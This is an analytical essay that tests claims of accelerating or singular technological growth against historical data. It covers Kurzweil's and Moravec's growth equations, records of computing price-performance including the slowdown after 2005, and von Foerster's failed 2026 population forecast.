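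The proposed end state is more speculative still. In his 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart argues that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into ever smaller and denser domains and finally reaches something like a black hole. He gives several reasons:

- The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that, at black-hole density, sending a signal across a computer takes about as long as changing one bit, so the delay between processor and memory disappears.
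- Time outside would appear to run very fast, which would let a civilisation watch the rest of cosmic history with little waiting.
- Black holes merge, so civilisations that had developed separately could eventually meet and compare what they knew.
- Some cosmologists speculate that black holes give rise to new universes, in which case intelligence might help to shape the next one.

Only Lloyd's calculation concerns computing power, and it describes a theoretical limit, not a machine that anyone knows how to build. The argument from time holds for an observer who hovers just outside the black hole, but one who falls in sees only a limited part of the outside future. Smart admits that a civilisation inside could never return or send anything out, and says it would have entered "a jail of its own choosing". The civilisation would also need to consist of structures smaller than atoms, since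 ordinary matter might not survive the journey. Smart notes that there are 25 powers of ten between the size of an atom and the smallest length in physics, but he knows of no way to build anything in that range.

He does offer two testable predictions, that young civilisations should leak radio signals and then fall silent, and that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations have had time to leave. Silence alone would not confirm the hypothesis, because an empty galaxy would also be silent. According to the forum post, the absence of visible aliens makes inward development more likely than expansion into space. This is partly true, because their absence rules out a galaxy full of visible, expanding civilisations. But if intelligent life is very rare, their absence hardly changes the odds between the two.

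The same post has a better argument for compact systems, based on the speed of light. Suppose an electronic mind thinks a million times faster than a person. It experiences a year in about 30 seconds, and light travels only 300 metres in what feels to it like one second. A message that takes a quarter of a second to go round the world takes nearly three days of the mind's time, so real-time conversation is possible only within a building or a small site. The post compares this to the period before the telegraph, when distant groups developed separately because news travelled slowly compared with thought.

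A mind whose parts must constantly exchange information therefore gains from being small, and the gain increases with its speed. But a small machine has less room to get rid of heat, so it must also use less energy per operation. The argument for small size applies to a single integrated mind or a closely linked calculation. Work that divides into independent parts can be spread over any distance with little loss.

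A whole civilisation might still spread out. Commenters on the post argue that an electronic mind could slow itself down for a long journey, and that one expansionist group would be enough to start colonising space. The author answers that a voyage lasting centuries is not worthwhile while local computing capacity doubles every few years. Another commenter replies that this advantage ends when computing stops improving. After that, whoever has claimed the most matter and energy has the advantage. The case for staying at home therefore depends on continued acceleration and cannot be evidence for it.

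### Feedback from computation to knowledge

Kurzweil gives the mathematics of his law of accelerating returns in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses V for the speed of computation per unit of cost, which is price-performance, and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. His first equation makes speed proportional to knowledge:

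V = c₁W

His second makes the growth of knowledge proportional to speed:

dW/dt = c₂V

Replacing V with c₁W gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at the constant percentage rate c₁c₂, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Since V is proportional to W, price-performance also grows exponentially. The loop by itself doesn't make the percentage growth rate increase. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to the square root of V, the loop would still exist, but W would grow only as t². Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, which is good evidence that feedback exists but little evidence of how strong it is.

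Kurzweil's data called for something faster than an exponential. By his estimate, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2005. To explain this, he adds the resources that society spends on computation, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing that this money buys, which is N times V:

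dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate is no longer constant. It is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially, at the same rate as spending. Adding up this growth rate over time gives the logarithm of W, so apart from a constant factor,

W = exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential. For example, suppose price-performance doubles every three years at first and spending doubles every decade. After ten years, price-performance doubles every 18 months, and after twenty, every nine months. If spending then stops growing, the doubling time stays at nine months and growth is exponential again. The acceleration comes entirely from the growth in spending, which Kurzweil assumes rather than derives. In this model, local capacity per dollar grows ever faster because the total amount of computing keeps expanding.

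His formula for the twentieth-century data gives S, the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. Kurzweil puts the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to the formula, 1,000 dollars would buy that much in about 2023, and one cent would be enough by 2037. By 2049, 1,000 dollars would buy the capacity of ten billion brains. He estimates that simulating every connection between neurons in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Using that figure would move the 2023 date only to about 2031, because growth is so fast by then.

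The formula fits poorly with the explanation that growth sped up because spending rose. Its growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year, so in the model spending on computation should also have grown by 1.2% a year. Kurzweil puts that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Counting back at 1.2% gives roughly half a trillion dollars in 1950, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. Actual spending must have grown many times faster. Either progress responds to spending much more weakly than it does in the model, or something else made the growth rate rise in Kurzweil's data.

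In an exchange published in 2003, Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed which assumptions would lead from this loop to the singularity that Vinge had described. Moravec changed the relation between speed and knowledge. Human engineers, he reasoned, had added knowledge at a fairly steady rate while computers sped up exponentially, so speed must rise exponentially with knowledge. With the constants set to 1, that means V = e^W. If computers then take over the production of knowledge, dW/dt = V = e^W, and the solution is

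W = −log(t∗ − t), V = 1/(t∗ − t)

Knowledge and speed both become infinite at t∗. Both also become infinite in finite time under the weaker assumption that speed rises as knowledge raised to any power above 1, because knowledge then follows the singular power law with r above 1.

| Growth of knowledge, dW/dt | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W | speed proportional to knowledge, constant spending | exponential |
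| e^t × W | the same, with spending growing exponentially | doubly exponential |
| W + W log W | knowledge gains from a network effect | doubly exponential |
| W² | speed proportional to the square of knowledge | singular |
| e^W | speed exponential in knowledge | singular |

Kurzweil repeats the singular cases in his appendix but doesn't adopt them. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential. He therefore prefers the network effect described earlier.

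The finite supply of matter and energy is a weak reason to prefer the doubly exponential equation to the singular ones, because a double exponential would also quickly exceed any finite limit. Either could still correctly describe growth before the limit.

Kurzweil assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, but his account of innovation better supports Moravec's assumption that speed is exponential in knowledge. Kurzweil calls his own assumption conservative because separate innovations usually multiply each other's effects. His examples include a more efficient type of circuit, a processor that starts one instruction before finishing the last, and a faster algorithm for analysing signals. If each innovation adds one unit of knowledge and multiplies speed by the same factor, speed is exponential in knowledge. If computers also produce innovations at a rate proportional to their speed,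 the growth is singular, meaning that speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

Kurzweil and Moravec disagree partly about how to measure W, which has no natural unit. The relation between V and W depends on whether W counts innovations or measures knowledge by the speed it makes possible. Eliminating W makes the difference easier to test. At constant spending, Kurzweil's first model gives dV/dt proportional to V, while Moravec's gives dV/dt proportional to V². They therefore disagree about whether faster computers raise the percentage growth rate of computer speed. If each innovation is harder to find than the last, even proportional growth may be too optimistic.

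### The succession of technologies

None of these equations contains a ceiling, although every particular technology has one. Vacuum tubes, for example, could become only so small and reliable. In Smart's combined J-shaped curve, growth continues past these ceilings because a new technology takes over each time. In his chapter, the old technology either becomes the base for its successor or dies out, and each successor's S-shaped curve is steeper than the last.

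A succession of S-curves does not have to accelerate, however. Suppose that each technology can go 1,000 times as far as its predecessor and that a new one takes over every 20 years. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so capacity doubles every two years on average, and the overall trend is exponential. Smart's accelerating curve requires either that the improvement from one technology to the next increases or that the intervals between them shrink. If the intervals keep halving, from 20 years to 10 to 5 and so on, they sum to 40 years and growth is singular. If the intervals stay at 20 years but the improvements fall from 1,000-fold to 100-fold and then to 10-fold, growth slows down.

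The historical sample is small, because computers have changed technology only four times, from mechanical to electromechanical parts, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The last change did not introduce a new kind of switch, since an integrated circuit is a way of making many transistors together. Each change depended on a particular discovery about materials or manufacturing, and the success of one gives little information about whether another is possible.

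When an established technology starts to improve more slowly, its customers still want better machines and investors can gain more by backing an alternative, so people will probably look for a successor and develop it quickly if they find one. But demand and investment can't ensure that a better technology exists or will be ready in time. Airlines, for example, wanted faster aircraft, and passenger jets replaced propeller planes within a few years. Yet most airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s, and the supersonic Concorde left service without a successor.

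Hindsight also affects this premise. A capability that is still improving will have had a successor technology at every step, because without one it would have stopped improving and would not have been selected as an example. Smart's account includes technologies that die out, but he always traces the leading edge through the survivors.

In the comments on *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, the author asks why exponential acceleration should ever peter out, since it is the overall pattern of history. A commenter replies that S-shaped growth is also the pattern of history, and asks why that should ever stop. Both descriptions can be true, because the combined curve can accelerate while each technology that contributes to it follows an S-curve. The author thinks that simplicity favours continued acceleration, because a reversal would add an extra assumption. But a ceiling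 adds only one number to the equation, and growth far below the ceiling gives almost no indication of its value.

Smart himself expects the succession of computing technologies to end. After today's electronics he foresees molecular machines, then computers that use structures at or below the scale of atoms, and finally black holes. He doesn't expect quantum computers to extend the series very far. Citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he writes that they would bring only a quadratic gain over conventional machines, not an exponential one. That is true of general search problems, though quantum computers should do far better on a few special tasks, such as factoring large numbers. The later technologies in Smart's series are so far only theoretical possibilities. If silicon reached its limit before a competitive replacement was ready, capacity per chip would level off until one arrived.

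## Which curves fit the history of computing hardware

If computing drives its own acceleration, the doubling time of local capacity should keep shrinking. Researchers can check this against records of calculators and computers that go back to the nineteenth century. The records show fast growth from the 1940s, a second acceleration in the 1980s, and a marked slowdown in ordinary processors after about 2005. Researchers have not settled whether the growth before 2005 followed one accelerating curve or several successive periods of exponential growth.

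### The long record of prices

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) estimated the price and speed of 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

No single test suits all these machines. Before the Second World War almost every commercial calculator only added, so Nordhaus measured those machines by how long an addition took. For later machines he used formulas that combine speed, memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles, and for recent ones he used standard sets of test programs, known as benchmarks. Small errors could build up when he linked these measures into one index, so he checked it by timing a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion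 multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person in this test, compared with 410 billion according to the index.

He then calculated the cost per computation. He spread a machine's price over its working life, assuming 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs. Adjusted for inflation, the cost per computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

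Nearly all of that fall came after the 1930s. Before World War II, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan at addition, averaging 75 seconds to the operator's 120. 1944 is the year that best divides Nordhaus's record in two, although the years on either side are also consistent with the data.

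Nordhaus also estimated a separate growth rate for each decade after 1945. Converted into doubling times for price-performance, his rates are:

| Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

Growth jumped in the 1940s, slowed over four decades, and jumped again in the 1980s, so it did not accelerate steadily. The two jumps are statistically strong, but the changes in 1955 and 1965 are within the margin of error. Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

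The figures from before 1945 are the weakest. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. A threefold error over the 55 years from 1890 to 1945 would change the growth rate by only two percentage points a year. Growth after the war was about 45 percentage points a year faster, so bad data cannot explain the acceleration.

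The computer scientist Jim Gray had earlier described the same history as three exponentials. In his lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, divided a system's speed by its price and found these doubling times:

- seven years from 1890 to 1960, before transistors took over
- 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, with separate electronic components
- one year from 1985, with chips that held very large numbers of transistors

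Gray's sequence looks much more like a smooth acceleration than Nordhaus's, but the two agree closely. Nordhaus's rates, averaged over Gray's three periods, give doubling times of 7.0, 2.1 and 1.0 years. Gray's seven-year figure therefore seems to average half a century of almost no progress with 15 years of very fast progress, and may not describe any single decade. Both men drew on Moravec's work, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

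Software may account for some of the last acceleration. Gray attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to improvements of 60% a year in hardware and 40% a year in software. Hardware alone would have taken about 18 months to produce each doubling.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of price index. Nordhaus's series for the decades around 1990 implies a doubling time of 1.2 to 1.4 years, while other academic studies imply 1.7 to 2.0. One reason is that a computer now contains much besides its processor. In late 2005, Intel sold a Pentium 4 chip for $218, and the Dell computer built around it cost $809. The other parts, such as disk drives and the case, probably fell in price more slowly than the chip.

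Kurzweil's formula misses the sudden speedup in the 1940s. Its doubling time shrinks gradually between 1900 and 1950, but in Nordhaus's data price-performance hardly changed from 1900 to 1940 and then began to double every year and a half.

### One accelerating curve or several exponentials

The most thorough statistical case for a single accelerating curve is by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used data that two other researchers, Koh and Magee, had published in 2006. Koh and Magee measured what a technology does for its users, whatever it is made of, so that punch cards and optical disks can appear in the same series. There are six series:

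| Function | Performance | Performance for the money |
|---|---|---|
| Storing information | bits per unit of volume | bits per dollar |
| Sending information | kilobits per second | kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar |
| Computing | million instructions per second | the same, per dollar |

Five of the six data series begin in the nineteenth century. Each includes only machines that beat all earlier ones, so a machine missing from the historical data matters only if it set a record.

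Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant exponential rate. Nagy and colleagues replaced the line with a more flexible curve:

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and speed, and λ determines the shape. The curve solves the power-law equation from earlier with r = 1 − λ, so growth is exponential when λ = 0 and hyperbolic when λ is negative.

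Nagy and colleagues also let errors be correlated, with the correlation fading as the years between them increase. Ordinary regression treats each data point as separate evidence, but a record far above the trend is likely to be soon followed by others above the trend, because later machines build on the same advance.

λ was negative in all six series, and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so a constant exponential rate fits none of them. On the fitted curves, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at the singularity, in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β. Each series has its own singularity date, but Nagy and colleagues considered the errors "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". Large errors are expected if r is only slightly above 1, because the date is then very sensitive to r.

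A series without a constant growth rate could consist of two exponentials with a break between them rather than a hyperbola, as Nordhaus's finding about the 1940s suggests. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson warned that picking the segments by eye lets people tell almost any story. Nagy and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the best year for a single break in each series. They also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential.

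A curve with more parameters, or adjustable numbers, nearly always fits better, so the curves were compared using the Bayesian information criterion. This score improves with a closer fit but includes a penalty for each parameter, which is larger for longer series. Counting the parameters that describe the errors, the two-part exponential has six, while the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each. The two-part exponential scored better than the hyperbola in all of the six series except kilobits per second. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. All these differences were too small to establish which curve is best.

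Nagy and colleagues still expect the two-part exponential to predict poorly. If the growth rate changed once without explanation, it could change again, and the curve doesn't indicate when. This is a fair objection to forecasting with the curve, but a less persuasive reason to prefer the hyperbola as a description of the past, because the score already included a penalty for the two-part curve's extra parameter.

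Nagy and colleagues also sketch a mechanism that could produce a hyperbola. Suppose an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last of them is complete. If the advances are largely independent, probability theory usually limits the arrival time to three families of distributions. By also assuming that the costs of independent technologies add up, they derive slower-than-exponential growth from one family, exponential growth from another and hyperbolic growth from the third. The mechanism allows acceleration but does not predict it, because which family applies can only be determined from data. The hyperbolic case also requires a last possible date for completing the advances, at which the cost reaches zero.

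A hyperbola predicts that the doubling time will keep shrinking until something stops it, while separate exponentials predict that it will stay the same until the next break, when it could get shorter or longer. In *The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) interpret a fitted singularity much as Johansen and Sornette did, as a sign that a different kind of growth must take over by the date of the singularity.

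Later work by some of the same researchers made the simple exponential look better as a forecasting tool. In a study covered by MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*, Nagy, Farmer, Jessika Trancik and others compared several rules for predicting how technologies improve. These included a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. According to Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, Wright's law was the most accurate and Moore's law came close behind, at least over a few decades. The two laws give the same forecast when production grows exponentially, as it did for many of the products.

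An exponential can thus be a good guide for twenty years even if it is wrong over a century. Wright's law also suggests that changes in production might change the growth rate, since costs should fall faster if production speeds up and more slowly if it slows down.

### The slowdown after 2005

Moore's law began as a count of components. In 1965 Gordon Moore plotted the number of transistors and other parts on chips made since 1959 and saw that it had doubled about once a year. He predicted that it would rise from 64 to about 65,000 by 1975, which it did. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. The popular figure of 18 months comes from his colleague David House, who was estimating the growth of speed and allowed for faster clocks as well as more components. (A chip's clock sets the pace at which it carries out its steps.)

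For about three decades, chips became faster as they gained components. The two gains came together because of a rule, now called Dennard scaling, that Robert Dennard and his team at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its former size, twice as many fit in the same area. The smaller transistors also switch about 40% faster and work at a lower voltage, so each uses about half the power. A chip of the same size then has twice the transistors and a faster clock but draws no more power.

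In the mid-2000s, designers had to stop lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off. Without lower voltages, shrinking the parts further while raising the clock speed would have overheated the chip. Clock speeds had doubled every 2.2 years, from about 5 million cycles a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, but they levelled off soon afterwards at around 3.5 billion. Transistors continued to shrink, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on one chip.

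Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* reproduces a chart from the US National Academies in which processor performance improved by more than 50% a year from 1985 to 2004 and more slowly from 2004 to 2010. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) continues the record to 2022 and matches benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs), the main general-purpose chips in most computers, to the chips' prices. Some of the scores measure how quickly a machine finishes one task, and others measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Extra cores improve the second kind of score but not necessarily the first.

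They also examined graphics processing units, or GPUs. These chips were originally for video and games, and do a great many simple calculations at once. Since about 2010 researchers have increasingly used them for machine learning. The GPU data came from the research organisation Epoch AI. Coyle and Hampton report growth in powers of ten, which convert to the following doubling times for price-performance, in years:

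| Chip and test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, whole numbers, many tasks | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| CPU, whole numbers, one task | 2.7 | 4.8 | 13, not clearly above zero growth |
| CPU, floating point, many tasks | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| CPU, floating point, one task | 1.9 | 3.6 | price-performance fell |
| GPU, floating point | no data | 2.1 (from 2006) | 3.7 |

Progress slowed in every row. In Coyle and Hampton's estimates, the doubling time for CPUs roughly doubled after 2005 on most of the tests, and the change is statistically significant on all but one. This suggests that progress had already slowed before the mid-2010s, although Coyle and Hampton emphasise the slowdown since then and write that there was none earlier in the century.

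A chip's price-performance can change without any change in its design, because its price also depends on the market. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing may have raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point work, and that shortages during the pandemic raised it further. Cloud computing prices fell fastest in late 2013, when new competitors entered the British market. The benchmarks come mainly from powerful servers, so phones and home computers may have followed a different trend.

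How much the overall trend slowed depends on how much of the world's computing GPUs are assumed to do. Coyle and Hampton estimate that between 2015 and 2022, the price-performance of CPUs and GPUs combined doubled every 16 years if GPUs did 5% of the world's computing by 2022, every 3.6 years if they did half, and every 5.1 years if their share matched their share of the work in the world's top supercomputers. The move to specialised chips preserved much of the growth, but only for the kinds of work those chips do well.

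These figures are hard to reconcile with the accelerating curves. From 2006 to 2022, the price-performance of GPUs rose about 70-fold, while Kurzweil's formula predicts a rise of about 56,000-fold. GPUs gained more on the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, which Coyle and Hampton did not count, but even another factor of 30 would leave them far short of the formula. Coyle and Hampton also fitted their trend to ordinary products rather than record-setting ones, which could explain some of the difference, but hardly a factor of hundreds.

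The hyperbolas of Nagy and colleagues fit no better, since they also require doubling times to keep shrinking. They did predict a change of regime before the singularity, and it arguably happened. But they could not predict when, and the change came soon after their data ended.

### Why whole systems can outgrow their chips

A computer's speed depends on how fast each processor runs, how many processors it has, and how well they work together. A system can therefore keep improving after its individual processors have stopped getting much faster. Between 1965 and 2015, the speed of the world's fastest computers grew by about twelve orders of magnitude, doubling about every 1.3 years, even though clock speeds stalled in the last decade of that period.

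In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed large computers at IBM, made an argument that suggests this should not work for long. Suppose some steps in a job must happen one after another, and these take up 10% of the time on one processor. With 64 processors, the other 90% finishes 64 times as fast, but the sequential steps take as long as before, so the whole job runs only 8.8 times as fast. No number of processors can make it run more than 10 times as fast.

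Amdahl assumed the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. A weather forecaster with 64 processors can divide the map into 64 times as many squares and give each processor a share. If the sequential part still takes 10% of the time, the machine does about 58 times as much work as a single processor would in the same period. Speed then rises almost in proportion to the number of processors.

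Training an AI model fits Gustafson's description fairly well, because many chips can process different parts of the data at the same time. The chips must still exchange results regularly, so the connections between them need to improve too. A system generally improves only as fast as its slowest essential part allows, so supercomputer designers have had to improve memory, cooling, communication and programming tools along with the chips.

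Growth also depends on demand. The cost of a factory for the most advanced chips has doubled about every four years, or every three by the estimate that Nagy and colleagues cite. A manufacturer can recover that money only if it sells far more chips, or more expensive ones, in each generation. New uses such as smartphones, internet services and AI created this demand. Adoption of any one product follows an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, so continued growth requires a succession of new markets as well as new technologies.

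This explains how exponential growth in systems can outlast exponential growth in chips, but it does not show that growth in systems will continue indefinitely. Every doubling that comes from adding processors means more hardware to buy, house and power. Parallel machines also do not speed up tasks that cannot be divided. The one-task rows in the table above show progress on those tasks, which has been the slowest.

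### Better chips and more chips

Supercomputers show how much difference the number of processors can make. In June 1993 the fastest machine was a CM-5, made by Thinking Machines, which had 1,024 processors and performed 59.7 billion floating-point operations a second. In November 2006 the fastest was IBM's Blue Gene/L, which had 131,072 processors and performed 280,600 billion. The record rose 4,700-fold in a little over 13 years, doubling every 1.1 years. But Blue Gene/L had 128 times as many processors, and each was only 37 times as fast, so speed per processor doubled every 2.6 years.

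That calculation somewhat understates the progress in chips. IBM chose slow, low-power processors to pack more of them together, and each CM-5 processor was bulkier. Even so, the fastest machine improved much more quickly than its parts did.

Nordhaus reports that an IBM supercomputer listed at $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Buyers paid more for processors that could work together on one problem. A record of the fastest machines is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a dollar buys.

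Energy efficiency is closer to a pure measure of better hardware. Between 1946 and 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. Speed per computer doubled at about the same rate in the same data, so a typical computer's power use must have stayed roughly constant, and the extra speed came almost entirely from more efficient hardware.

The other extreme is the total capacity of all the world's computers. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated it from 1986 to 2007 by tracking 60 old and new technologies. They measured computing capacity in instructions per second and, as Hilbert and López (2012) explain, storage and communication in bits after ideal compression. In 2007 the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions a second. That capacity had grown by 58% a year, doubling about every 18 months. Storage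 grew by 23% a year and two-way telecommunication by 28%. In USC Annenberg's *Ph.D. student calculates how much information is in the world*, Hilbert described this growth as exponential, though 21 years is too short to exclude a gradual change in the rate.

Combining these two series does not give a reliable estimate of growth in spending, which should equal growth in the total divided by growth in price-performance. Nordhaus's price-performance grew by 84% to 110% a year over most of the same period, while the total grew by only 58%. That would mean the world spent less on computers every year, but it actually spent more. The two series measure performance differently and cover different machines. Estimating how much growth came from better hardware and how much from extra purchases requires figures for both from a single consistent set of data.

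Total output is also a poor guide to whether growth has a ceiling. Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological model for growth of volumes digital data*, fitted two curves to seven yearly figures for the amount of digital data people produced from 2006 to 2012. An exponential curve had a correlation of 0.9997 with the data, and a logistic curve had 0.9999. He preferred the logistic curve, which levels off at 13.2 zettabytes a year (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes) and predicted that output would reach 90% of that level by 2020. Industry estimates for 2020 exceed 60 zettabytes. All seven points lay on the early part of the logistic curve, where the equations imply that it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

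In AI, the figure that attracts most attention is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. According to Coyle and Hampton, it has been rising, and at an accelerating pace for recent large general-purpose models. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer manages to use, and the training time. If a developer uses 16 times as many chips, each four times as fast, for twice as long, training compute rises 128-fold, or seven doublings, only two of which come from faster chips.

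Of these measures, operations per chip, per joule and per dollar strictly measure local capacity. Operations per dollar is the least strict of the three, since prices also respond to shortages and competition. The speed of a cluster is local only if the whole cluster counts as one machine. By the mid-2020s the largest AI clusters linked more than 100,000 chips, so much of their growth came from higher spending by their owners. Training compute measures use rather than capacity, because a developer can raise it by running the same machine for longer. The world's installed stock is a global total, so it isn't a local measure either.

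Better chips and bigger purchases affect each other. Cheaper computation makes new uses worthwhile, which increases demand. If Wright's law holds for chips, the extra production then lowers costs further. Heavy spending on clusters could therefore speed up local growth after a delay. The GPU record up to 2022 shows no sign of this, since the doubling time lengthened while the use of GPUs spread.

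The following table gives the doubling times for the main series and the curve that the evidence best supports for each.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time (years) | Best-supported curve | Local? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, all computers | before 1945 | no clear trend | nearly flat | yes |
| Price-performance, all computers | 1945–1985 | 1.9 | exponential, slowing towards the end | yes |
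| Price-performance, all computers | 1985–2006 | 1.0 | faster exponential | yes |
| Six records for storage, communication and computing | nineteenth century to early 2000s | shrinking | hyperbola or two exponentials, undecided | mostly |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1.6 | exponential | yes |
| Price-performance, CPUs, many tasks | 2000–2022 | from 1.2 to 6 or 7 | slower than exponential | yes |
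| Price-performance, GPUs | 2006–2022 | from 2.1 to 3.7 | slower than exponential | yes |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1965–2015 | 1.3 | exponential | only as one machine |
| World's general-purpose computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 1.5 | exponential | no |

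## World population and output, where a hyperbola was tried before

The best-known forecast from a hyperbola was about human population. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a hyperbola to one to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to a United Nations estimate reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. The forecast failed even though the curve had fitted the earlier estimates well, so it is a useful guide to how such curves go wrong.

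### The forecast for 2026

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist who helped found cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. He and his two colleagues began with the usual model of a population in a confined space, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. Crowding and competition slow the population's growth, so it follows a logistic curve. They argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. Humanity might eventually act as a single player in a game against nature, they suggested, and a larger coalition might play it better.

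They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the size of the population, N, in proportion to N^(1/k). The best fit to the data was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The exponent 0.99 is their estimate of k. It makes the returns parameter r, which equals 1 + 1/k, almost exactly 2, so each doubling of the population uses up about half of the time left.

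The three researchers used 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, after removing any that seemed to copy another. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years, so naming an exact day was a joke. The chosen day was a Friday the 13th and, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out, von Foerster's 115th birthday.

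Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same equation. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The researchers thought a forecaster in 1960 could come within about ten. But these margins measure only how closely the data determine the curve if population keeps following it, and don't include the chance that the equation will stop applying.

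The following table compares the curve with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the middle of each year.

| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell behind it only from about 1993. But the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still slightly above the forecast in 1994. The curve passed today's 8.3 billion in about 2004. Moving the singularity to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, would still put the curve at about 33 billion today, four times the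 actual population.

The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) dates its peak to 1968, at 2.1% a year. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen puts the peak in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*. On the curve, growth was only 1.7% a year in 1968 and did not reach 2.1% until about 1980. Population was therefore ahead of the curve when its growth began to slow, and it stayed ahead for about 25 years. Anyone comparing only total population with the forecast would have seen no problem until the 1990s.

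### More people, more ideas, more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a more specific cause for the hyperbola. He reasoned that any number of people can use an idea at once, so if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions that can benefit everyone. For most of history, better technology meant more food, which let more people survive, and the population grew until living standards fell back to near subsistence.

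In the simplest version, population P is proportional to the level of technology T, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors:

P = cT

dT/dt = gPT

Together these give dP/dt = gP², the hyperbola with r = 2. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population until recent times.

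He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is the same order as their sizes, as the theory predicts. But there are few such regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals. Within the largest region, invention was concentrated in particular places and periods, such as Song China and Renaissance Italy, so the number of people cannot be the only cause.

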